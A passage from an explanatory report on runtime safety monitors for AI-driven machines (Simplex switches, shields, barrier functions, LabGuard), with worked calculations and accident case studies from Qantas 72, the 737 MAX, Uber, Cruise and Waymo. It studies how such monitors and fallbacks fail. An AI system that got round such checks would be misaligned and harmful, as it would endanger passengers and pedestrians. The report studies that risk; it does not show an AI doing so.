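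The untrusted controller can be almost anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on these designs, lists human pilots and neural networks as examples. It describes a school of thought that focuses verification mostly on the fallback, the monitor and the decision logic, as a way to certify systems whose main controller could never meet current standards. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies the idea to vehicles that follow a planned path, with a conventional controller as the fallback for a learned one.

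### Why the edge of danger is too late

The decision logic needs a definition of "while the fallback can still cope". *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) first defines admissible states as those that satisfy every safety constraint and operating limit. It then defines recoverable states as a subset of these from which the fallback can keep the system inside the subset forever.

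A state can be admissible without being recoverable. Foo's slides compare switching at the edge of the admissible states to braking a car just before it hits a wall. Suppose the shuttle approaches a wall at 8 metres per second and can slow by 4 metres per second every second. Its state is admissible as long as it has not touched the wall. If the switch happens with 1 metre left, the shuttle hits the wall at about 7.5 metres per second, even with the fallback braking as hard as possible.

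Ignoring delays, the shuttle is recoverable if its distance *d* from the wall is at least its braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*), which is 8 metres at this speed. But switching at 8 metres is also too late, because the decision logic runs only at intervals. The worst case below assumes that the logic runs ten times a second and that the driving model can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.

1. The check finds the shuttle just beyond the switching distance and lets the model continue.
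2. Before the next check, the shuttle travels 0.81 metres and speeds up to 8.2 metres per second.
3. The fallback takes over and needs 8.4 metres to stop.

So the switch has to act at about 9.2 metres. A half-second brake delay increases that distance to about 13.3 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general technique of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long one interval lasts.

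For a machine with many interacting quantities, Sha used a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from a stable resting state that never increases while the fallback is in control. A machine that starts below a given level of this measure therefore stays below it. Engineers look for the largest region of this kind that fits within the machine's limits, and switch to the fallback when the machine reaches the region's surface. For the controllers Sha considered, the region is an ellipsoid. It may leave out states from which the fallback could recover, which would make some interventions unnecessary. Where no precise model exists, as in much of chemical process control, engineers may have to find the region by experiment.

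The system also needs a rule for returning control to the driving model. If the model still doesn't detect the wall, it will speed up as soon as it regains control and the fallback will have to brake again, so the shuttle will lurch towards the wall in short bursts. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses separate conditions for taking control and returning it. The shuttle's fallback could return control once the shuttle has stopped and both radar and laser ranging show a clear road.

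### When the fallback is not there

These checks don't help if the fallback doesn't run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that a Simplex system is safe only if the fallback and the decision logic execute correctly in every control cycle. If an operating system fault crashes either of them, the system's safety is no longer guaranteed.

Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component meets its deadlines, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. He suggests building the simple controller directly into a programmable chip so that an operating system crash cannot affect it.

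A separate chip doesn't give the decision logic better information. If a learned detector supplies the distance to the wall, the decision logic will also miss any obstacle the detector misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, with the learned and safety parts cooperating. An earlier variant, Neural Simplex, passes limited information from the safe controller to the complex one so that the fallback takes over less often.

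### A safe distance from the vehicle ahead

The first rule on the shuttle's list concerns a vehicle ahead that brakes hard. The recoverable set is larger than for a wall because the vehicle ahead also needs some distance to stop, but the shuttle's designers must make assumptions about how that vehicle is driven. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that relies on such assumptions.

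Let *v* be the speed of the rear vehicle and *u* that of the leader. The derivation assumes the worst on both sides.

1. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate *B*. It stops after *u*²/(2*B*).
2. During its reaction time *ρ*, the rear vehicle not only fails to brake but accelerates at a rate *a*. It covers *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 and reaches the speed *v* + *aρ*.
3. The rear vehicle then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. It needs at most another (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) to stop.
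4. The gap must make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough when the leader brakes at least as hard as the rear vehicle, because once the leader is slower, it stays slower, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

The table uses a reaction time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 metres per second squared for the rear vehicle and 8 for the front vehicle. The shuttle never drives faster than about 8 metres per second, so the second row shows a faster vehicle for comparison.

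| Speed of both vehicles | Safe gap if the rear vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² | Safe gap if it brakes at only 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 10 m | 21 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 40 m | 96 m |

The last column could represent a wet or icy road. Suppose the faster vehicle follows at 40 metres, the distance the formula requires for good brakes, but can slow at only 2 metres per second squared. If the leader brakes fully, the faster vehicle hits it at about 53 km/h. The monitor followed its rule and the proof behind the rule is valid, but the proof assumed stronger braking than the road allowed.

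Assumptions about the leader can fail too. If the leader hits a stationary lorry, it stops much faster than brakes would allow, and the formula's allowance for its stopping distance no longer applies. The safe gap at 20 metres per second then rises from 40 to about 65 metres. If designers always assume the worst, the vehicle leaves 96 metres free, and on a busy road others are likely to pull into the gap and make it too short again.

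Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and the vehicle must then make a "proper response", which here means braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS rules for driving in one lane, including when two vehicles approach each other head-on and both must be able to stop. If the shuttle and a car each travel at 8 metres per second, with the same reaction time and acceleration, and brake at 4 metres per second squared, they need about 29 metres between them.

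*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS is meant to guarantee that a vehicle will not cause an accident, but not that it will never be involved in one. Responsibility for a collision falls on whoever did not make the proper response. If a lorry hits the shuttle from behind at a red light, passengers may die even though the shuttle followed every rule.

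### Shields

The following-distance rule came from a formula because the motion of two vehicles in a lane is simple. A shield is a small component attached to a larger system to correct its outputs. It handles more complicated rules by having a computer search every possibility in advance. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them in 2018 to systems that learn by trial and error.

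The designers first write a finite model of the system and its surroundings. They then treat safety as a game. The system makes a move, the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The computer works backwards from the losing states:

1. Mark every state in which the rule has already been broken.
2. Mark every state in which each available move gives the environment a reply that leads to a marked state.
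3. Repeat the second step until no new states appear.

The unmarked states are those from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. At runtime, the shield permits only moves that keep the system in these states.

Imagine a robot in a warehouse aisle of six cells in a row, closed at both ends. Cell 2 has a recess beside it that only the robot fits into. A cart that the robot does not control also moves along the aisle. In each turn, first the robot and then the cart moves one cell or stays. They must never be in the same cell.

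Suppose the robot is in cell 2, the cart is in cell 4, and the robot's learned controller proposes moving to cell 1 to fetch something. The move would cause no immediate collision, but the cart could then move to cell 3. If the robot then returned to cell 2, the cart could enter the same cell. If the robot stayed in cell 1, the cart could move to cell 2 and trap it. The shield therefore blocks the move. It would permit the same move with the cart in cell 5, because the robot could still get back to the recess. If the cart then moved to cell 4, the shield would permit only the retreat to cell 2.

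The rule "never share a cell" does not mention dead ends or recesses. The search derived the need to keep an escape route open, so nobody had to foresee the trap. This is the main benefit for a designer whose list of scenarios is incomplete, but it applies only to traps that the model contains.

The example also shows how the guarantee limits the robot. Real carts do not target the robot, but the model allows for a cart that does, so the robot loses access to cell 1 much of the time. The designers could rule out such behaviour in the model, but the guarantee would then depend on real carts never behaving that way. The model also grows quickly with the number of carts. The aisle has 42 combinations of robot and cart positions with one cart, and would have more than 400 million with ten.

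Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several simulated tasks, including one in which a robot in a grid had to avoid walls and another moving robot. Without a shield, a learner normally has to collide with things before it learns to avoid them. The shield removes unsafe moves from the start of training. This protection is only as good as the match between the model and the world, which can be perfect in a simulated grid.

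### Control barrier functions

Dividing a road into cells is crude, since speed and distance vary continuously. A control barrier function does a similar job without the grid. Engineers choose a function *h* of the system's state that is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The monitor then permits only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, *h* never drops below its starting value times e^(−*αt*), so it never becomes negative.

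Suppose the shuttle could change its speed instantly and *h* is the distance *d* to a wall. The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, so the inequality becomes *v* ≤ *αd*. With *α* equal to 1 per second, the shuttle may drive at up to 8 metres per second when the wall is 8 metres away and 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away. The monitor passes any lower speed unchanged and reduces any higher one to the limit.

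Real brakes cannot follow this rule. To slow down along the limit from 8 metres away, the shuttle would have to brake at 8 metres per second squared, twice what it can manage. The function has to take braking into account. A better choice is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

which is the distance left over after full braking at the rate *b*, and is zero exactly at the edge of the recoverable set. The inequality then limits the shuttle's acceleration to at most *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1). At 8 metres per second, with *b* equal to 4 metres per second squared and *α* to 1 per second, this gives the following limits.

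| Distance to the wall | Distance left after full braking (*h*) | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12 m | 2 m/s² |
| 16 m | 8 m | 0 (the shuttle may hold its speed) |
| 12 m | 4 m | −2 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 8 m | 0 | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

A Simplex switch would leave the driving model in control until about 9 metres and then brake fully. The barrier function starts restricting the model much earlier, but mildly, which passengers would probably prefer. A larger *α* delays the intervention. When there are several commands, such as steering and braking together, the monitor usually solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the safe combination closest to the proposed one.

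Engineers have to find *h* themselves, and it must be a function whose limits the machine can stay within. The first attempt above shows how a plausible choice can fail. The inequality also has to hold at every instant, so a monitor that runs ten times a second needs an extra margin, as the Simplex switch did.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser filter of this type on a simulated laboratory robot. The filter steers the arm's joints away from their end positions by a fixed margin and caps their speed at 80 percent of the maximum. It does not solve an optimisation problem, and its developers do not claim the guarantee of a true barrier function. On a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the robot's learned controller completed 3 of 30 attempts without any filter and averaged 1.9 collisions per attempt. With the filter, it completed 9 of 30 and averaged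 0.7 collisions. The reduction in collisions is encouraging, but the remaining collisions show that the filter is still far from providing the guarantee of a true barrier function.

### Checking the output or checking the system

An output monitor can judge a command or wait to see its effect on the system. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) prefer waiting to see the effect when there is time. A monitor that judges commands discards any that fall outside its rules, even if the AI has found a better way to do the job. Monitoring the system's state instead lets the AI act freely until the last moment when an intervention would still work.

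How long that takes depends on the machine. Suppose a chemical tank is at 60 degrees, must not exceed 80 and warms by at most 1 degree a minute with the heater fully on. The monitor can let a strange heating command run for many minutes, since the old controller can still turn the heater off in time. If the shuttle swerves towards a pedestrian a metre away, the first visible change in its path may come too late, so the monitor has to check the steering command before it takes effect.

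Monitoring the state can also reveal failures that don't show in the commands. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot that closes its gripper without securing the cup. The command is correct and the gripper carries it out, so a monitor that checked only commands would let the robot carry on. If the cup held acid, that could injure someone.

Winther and Fredriksen consider two ways of adding AI to an existing machine. In the first, the machine already has an independent safety function, such as the trip system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The AI's mistakes cause needless shutdowns, which make the plant less reliable but not unsafe. Its operators can add a monitor that returns control to the old control logic before a shutdown becomes necessary. They only have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function.

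In the second case, the old control logic was itself responsible for safety. The monitor and the old logic now have to provide safety together, as in a Simplex system, and engineers have to support three claims that closely match the recognition, response and integrity conditions.

They also argue that it doesn't matter whether the AI keeps learning in service, because such designs treat it as a black box. This holds if the bounds and the fallback were designed for every command the AI could issue. In practice, engineers often calibrate monitors to the current version of the AI. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) examines upgrades to a robot's skill module, which can also break the assumptions behind the fallback.

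In a simulation of six rounds of upgrades on a robot arm, the robot completed 72.9 percent of its tasks when new versions went straight into use, but by the last round 60 percent of activations were unsafe. When each version first had to pass checks, including one on whether fallbacks and safe stops still worked, success fell slightly, to 67.4 percent, and there were no unsafe activations. Tests in an isolated simulation missed 40 percent of the harmful changes, which were found only by running the new version in the background alongside the old one. If a version went wrong after activation, returning to the old one succeeded in about 80 percent of cases, which is low for a last resort.

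### Harm that shows too late

Every check so far depends on a boundary that someone can measure before harm occurs, such as the point at which a drone would stall. An AI system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis may have no such boundary.

A fixed-wing drone stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, often because it is flying too slowly. Instruments can measure airspeed and angle, flight tests establish the limit, and lowering the nose in time restores lift. An output monitor can therefore block a command that would pull the nose up too far, without knowing how the AI that issued it works.

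Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure, both of which can do harm in excess. A fixed cap on doses would catch a tenfold error, but a dose well within the usual range can still be wrong for a particular patient. The damage may appear only hours later, when the dose can't be taken back and the harm is hard to distinguish from the illness itself. Withholding treatment can also kill, so there is no obvious fallback. The monitor would need to predict the patient's response, which is the same problem the AI was supposed to solve.

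For outputs of this second kind, other measures have to provide most of the protection. The hierarchy of controls, long used in workplace safety, ranks these measures in order of preference.

| Control | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Close the street to other traffic and fence off the pavement |
| Substitute something less dangerous | Use a lighter, slower vehicle |
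| Engineering controls | Fit an output monitor and independent brakes |
| Administrative controls | Train remote staff and suspend the service in heavy rain |
| Personal protective equipment | Give road workers on the route high-visibility clothing |

Output monitors fall between elimination and administrative controls. In the sepsis case, elimination would mean not letting the AI decide doses, and having a doctor approve each dose would be an administrative control. The doctor can consider things the AI doesn't know, but may come to approve its suggestions out of habit.

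Around January 2025, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a research centre at the University of York, announced a white paper on the growing use of the term "guardrails" in discussions of risks from AI models. The term can mislead because it suggests tested protection against a known hazard. Engineers put a guardrail on a mountain road where they have found a drop, and they have tested how heavy a vehicle it can stop. In discussions of AI, the term may refer to a verified switch, a learned filter or a sentence of instructions to a language model, which provide very different protection. It also suggests that the AI's task is already settled and only needs limits. Starting with guardrails therefore skips the top of the hierarchy, which is deciding whether the AI should have the task.

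### Turning written rules into checks

Many workplaces already have written safety rules that could serve as output policies, but only people can apply them as written. LabGuard, the source of the pouring robot's filter, is mainly an attempt to translate such rules into a form machines can apply. Yang and colleagues start from sentences in safety manuals, chemical hazard statements and similar documents. For example, one rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture releases chlorine gas.

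A language model converts the sentence into a form with six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the actions the rule applies to (here pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check, the severity and the response. A conventional program rejects forms that are incomplete or name unknown substances, and turns the rest into checks. For example, before the robot pours acid into a beaker, a check looks up what the beaker contains and blocks the action if the record shows bleach. The language model does not run while the robot is moving, so it cannot slow down the control loop or change how it interprets a rule.

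The data for training and testing the translation consist of 203 rules and several paraphrases of each, 812 examples in all, reviewed by five annotators. The best version of the system uses a small language model trained on these examples, with hand-written patterns to identify substances. On rules from a type of document absent from its training data, it reproduced the annotators' condition exactly in only 23 percent of cases. It was much better at identifying the actions a rule applies to. Yang and colleagues believe that this accounts for most of the safety benefit, because the ready-made checks can fill in much of the rest.

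In the main result, unsafe events occurred in 39.5 percent of simulated runs when the untrained language model translated the robots' checks, and in 23.8 percent when the best version did. The robots had checks in both cases, so the difference measures the quality of translation, not the effect of adding checks. Translating with simple text patterns and no language model gave 34.2 percent.

A separate test replayed 100 prepared scenarios, of which 70 were unsafe.

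| Source of the checks | Unsafe scenarios caught | Unsafe scenarios missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 34 | 36 | 9 |
| LabGuard's best version | 41 | 29 | 7 |
| Rules translated by people | 54 | 16 | 4 |

The last row shows what perfect translation would achieve. LabGuard would still miss 16 scenarios because it has no type of check for them. Some of them involve reactions that give off heat, which the system doesn't track. The best version missed 29 scenarios, so the other 13 were failures to translate a rule. Better language models could reduce those 13, but catching the remaining 16 would require engineers to write new kinds of check.

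In the final tests, the robot carried out 14 ordinary laboratory tasks in simulation. LabGuard intervened in fewer than 0.5 percent of control steps, and the success rate did not fall in any task. Success at heating liquids rose from 33 to 47 percent, but results varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. The tests do not show how many accidents the checks prevented, because only LabGuard recorded violations, and it was switched off in the comparison runs.

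Yang and colleagues did not test a physical robot, which they note would add sensor noise and calibration errors. The check on the beaker compares the robot's command with a record of the beaker's contents. That record is always right in the simulation, but it can be wrong in a real laboratory, where people also move bottles. If a technician has poured bleach into the beaker without telling the system, the record will still show an empty beaker and the check will let the robot add the acid.

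## What have such checks done in real accidents and rescues?

Most of the monitors described so far protected simulated machines. Accident reports show what similar checks have done when people were at risk. Investigators reconstruct accidents second by second, but a check that works on an ordinary day leaves almost no record, so these cases are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail. The two airliners and the fighter aircraft below used conventional automation without machine learning. The Uber, Cruise and Waymo cars used learned models to recognise other road users, alongside ordinary code.

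### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

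The important spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The computers had a filter for such errors, which worked roughly as follows.

1. The computers normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2.
2. If either value strayed too far from the median of all three units, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the deviation lasted more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
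4. If the deviation ended sooner, they returned to current values after the 1.2 seconds.

A single short spike therefore had no effect. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it. If the true angle were 2 degrees and the spike read 50, for example, the average would be 26 degrees, which would mean that the aircraft was about to stall. The computers' stall protection responded by lowering the nose.

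Airbus had foreseen false spikes but not this timing, so the coverage condition failed even though the scenario was already on the list. Recognition also failed, because the filter accepted a false value. The stall protection then responded to that value as designed, and caused the injuries by intervening when nothing was wrong. The median of the three values would have been 2 degrees, although averaging evens out the difference between sensors on opposite sides of the nose when an aircraft slips sideways.

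This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, according to the ATSB report as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. One event gives only a rough rate, about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within aviation's limit for a "hazardous" failure but well above the limit for a catastrophic one. Ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to reveal the gap. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to a separate ATSB notice (2011).

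### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false angle of attack reading.

Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle properly when its nose was high. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which affects pitch more than the surfaces a pilot moves with the column. MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was wrong by about 21 degrees. On the Ethiopian aircraft, according to the preliminary report, the left sensor read about 75 degrees while the right never exceeded about 15. Comparing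 the two sensors would have exposed the error in both cases.

MCAS's output had no effective limit either. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the figure in Boeing's original safety assessment. If the pilots corrected the movement and the false reading continued, MCAS activated again a few seconds later. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea.

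Boeing had considered an unwanted MCAS activation but rated it "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Certification rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, but the lower rating made a single sensor acceptable. Boeing had therefore identified the hazard but underrated its severity, and it relied on pilots it hadn't told about MCAS to correct it. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and that crew survived by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor too, but by then they were flying so fast that they could hardly turn the stabiliser by hand.

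The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with changes to MCAS's input and output. The computers now compare the two sensors' readings and disable MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS may activate only once for each high-angle event, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

### Uber in Tempe

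On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The human operator at the wheel was looking at her phone. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

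| Time before impact | Response of the driving system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 seconds | The system classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises that a collision is imminent, but suppresses braking. |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounds an alarm and starts to slow down gently. |

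The NTSB found that the design of Uber's self-driving system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). The system predicted an object's path partly from its label and assumed, for example, that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could have corrected its prediction using the pedestrian's movement, because two positions half a second apart are enough to calculate speed and direction. But each time her label changed, the system treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

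Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms were causing needless hard braking. During that second the system was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system only slowed gently, even though braking harder would have made the impact slower and less likely to kill.

By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 28 km/h without the delay, instead of the actual speed of about 63 km/h. This assumes that it braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 22 metres away and travelling at about 19 metres per second. If the brakes had needed a quarter of a second to respond, it would have hit her at about 40 km/h.

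All four conditions failed here. The design had no provision for the scenario, recognition came late, and the response was suppressed. Integrity failed because Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, whose radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. That braking system was a simple, independent monitor of the kind used in Simplex designs. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with it switched on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

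### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car moved the second time because its system had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The system's fallback after a side impact was to leave the traffic lane, which is sensible if the impact is minor because a stationary car can cause another crash. The system had also lost track of the pedestrian once she was beneath the car.

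The first impact may have been unavoidable, since she landed directly in front of the taxi. But the taxi then stopped, and it could have avoided dragging her by staying still. The response condition failed because a manoeuvre that is safe after most collisions was wrong here. Any fallback that moves the vehicle needs its own check, for instance that nobody is underneath or touching it. Until a sensor could confirm this, the safer choice would have been to remain stationary and call a person for help, although this would block more lanes after minor collisions.

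Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. It estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a company's vehicles could drive for years before having such a collision.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

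American states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is extended. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule, even though legislators had specified both the scenario and the response.

In September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the regulator considered similar incidents very likely to have occurred already.

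Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars also had a rule against impeding priority vehicles, which included school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts other road users' behaviour. After the update, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way. The priority-vehicle rule predated the update and had not caused this behaviour before.

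The checks covered these situations and at first recognized them, since the cars stopped. The response failed because one rule overrode another. Testing each rule separately might not have revealed the problem, which appeared only after an upgrade to a different part of the system. Because upgrades can cause such problems, robot developers such as Qin and colleagues retest fallbacks before they activate a new version.

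Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for an active school bus took priority over making room. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to the company, Topka (2025) noted that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by then. Some of these violations may have had other causes, although not every violation leads to a citation.

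Violations continued after the correction. By late January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. One of them, on 12 January, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings, describes the sequence:

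1. The car, which was empty, stopped for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road.
2. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out.
4. The car drove past the bus.

This time the recognition error was made by the human assistant, whose role was to make recognition more reliable. The car had been correctly cautious before it sent the assistant its question. A stricter output policy could have kept the car stationary whenever its sensors and the assistant disagreed, but the car would then also have waited behind some buses that were only parked. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them just behind the Waymo.

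Waymo says that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. In a statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its safety chief said that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's cars had committed about two dozen in the first half of the school year, or roughly 50 a year at that rate. Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than about half a percent of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin, a share which the statement did not include.

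In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told the news agency it had received no citations since March. Changes made after the recall, which was meant to fix the problem, may therefore have helped.

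### Floods, roadworks and hand signals

Floodwater, the fourth scenario on the imaginary shuttle's list, led to a real recall in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The shuttle's rule of stopping short of the water would have been enough, because the car had already detected the hazard.

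Waymo's first remedy was to use its maps and forecasts to exclude roads and weather conditions with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but did not improve how the car behaves when it reaches floodwater. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

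NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two causes for the 13 incursions into freeway construction zones that led to another 2026 recall. Six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps. Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane because they did not recognise the zone, or gave higher priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Giving priority to another hazard resembles the school bus fault, because a rule meant to protect people led the car into a different danger.

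Waymo stopped freeway trips and changed its software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and make cars slow down when they might be in one. All driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone again, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). In response, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. The November construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but people work on foot in such zones, and a car at freeway speed would probably kill anyone it hit.

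Ten days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for traffic that people direct by hand, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the motoring site AutoSpies, a less dependable source than the filings, reports that a Waymo car stopped at an intersection in May when an officer signalled it to, then moved off and collided with another vehicle after passing traffic hid the officer from view.

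If that account is right, the car lost information it already had, much as Uber's system lost Herzberg's earlier positions and Cruise's lost track of the woman under the car. The checks described earlier mostly evaluate the present reading or command. Enforcing a rule such as "stay until the officer waves you on" requires a monitor that stores earlier events and keeps the order in force while the officer is out of sight.

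### A child between parked cars

A crash like the pedestrian scenario on the shuttle's list has also happened. On 23 January 2026, a child got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

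Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to below 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. The company estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If that estimate is right, the system probably spared her a worse injury. However, the car had been going faster than the shuttle's speed cap would allow beside parked vehicles.

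The car was going only slightly too fast to stop in time. By the stopping-distance formula, a car that reaches the child at 10 km/h would have stopped just short of her if it had been travelling about 1.5 km/h slower before braking. The result changes little with the assumed reaction time or braking strength. A vehicle loses most of its speed in the last metres of braking, so lowering a speed cap slightly can prevent a collision. NHTSA is examining how the cars should behave near schools, including their speed.

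### Pulling fighter aircraft up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014, has the clearest record of rescues. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted, or unconscious after a tight turn has drained blood from the brain.

The system holds a digital map of the terrain. Many times a second, it calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. The system takes control only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the terrain. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

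A simplified example shows how late it can wait. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 50 degrees and 300 metres per second.

1. Rolling upright takes about a second, during which the aircraft loses 230 metres of height.
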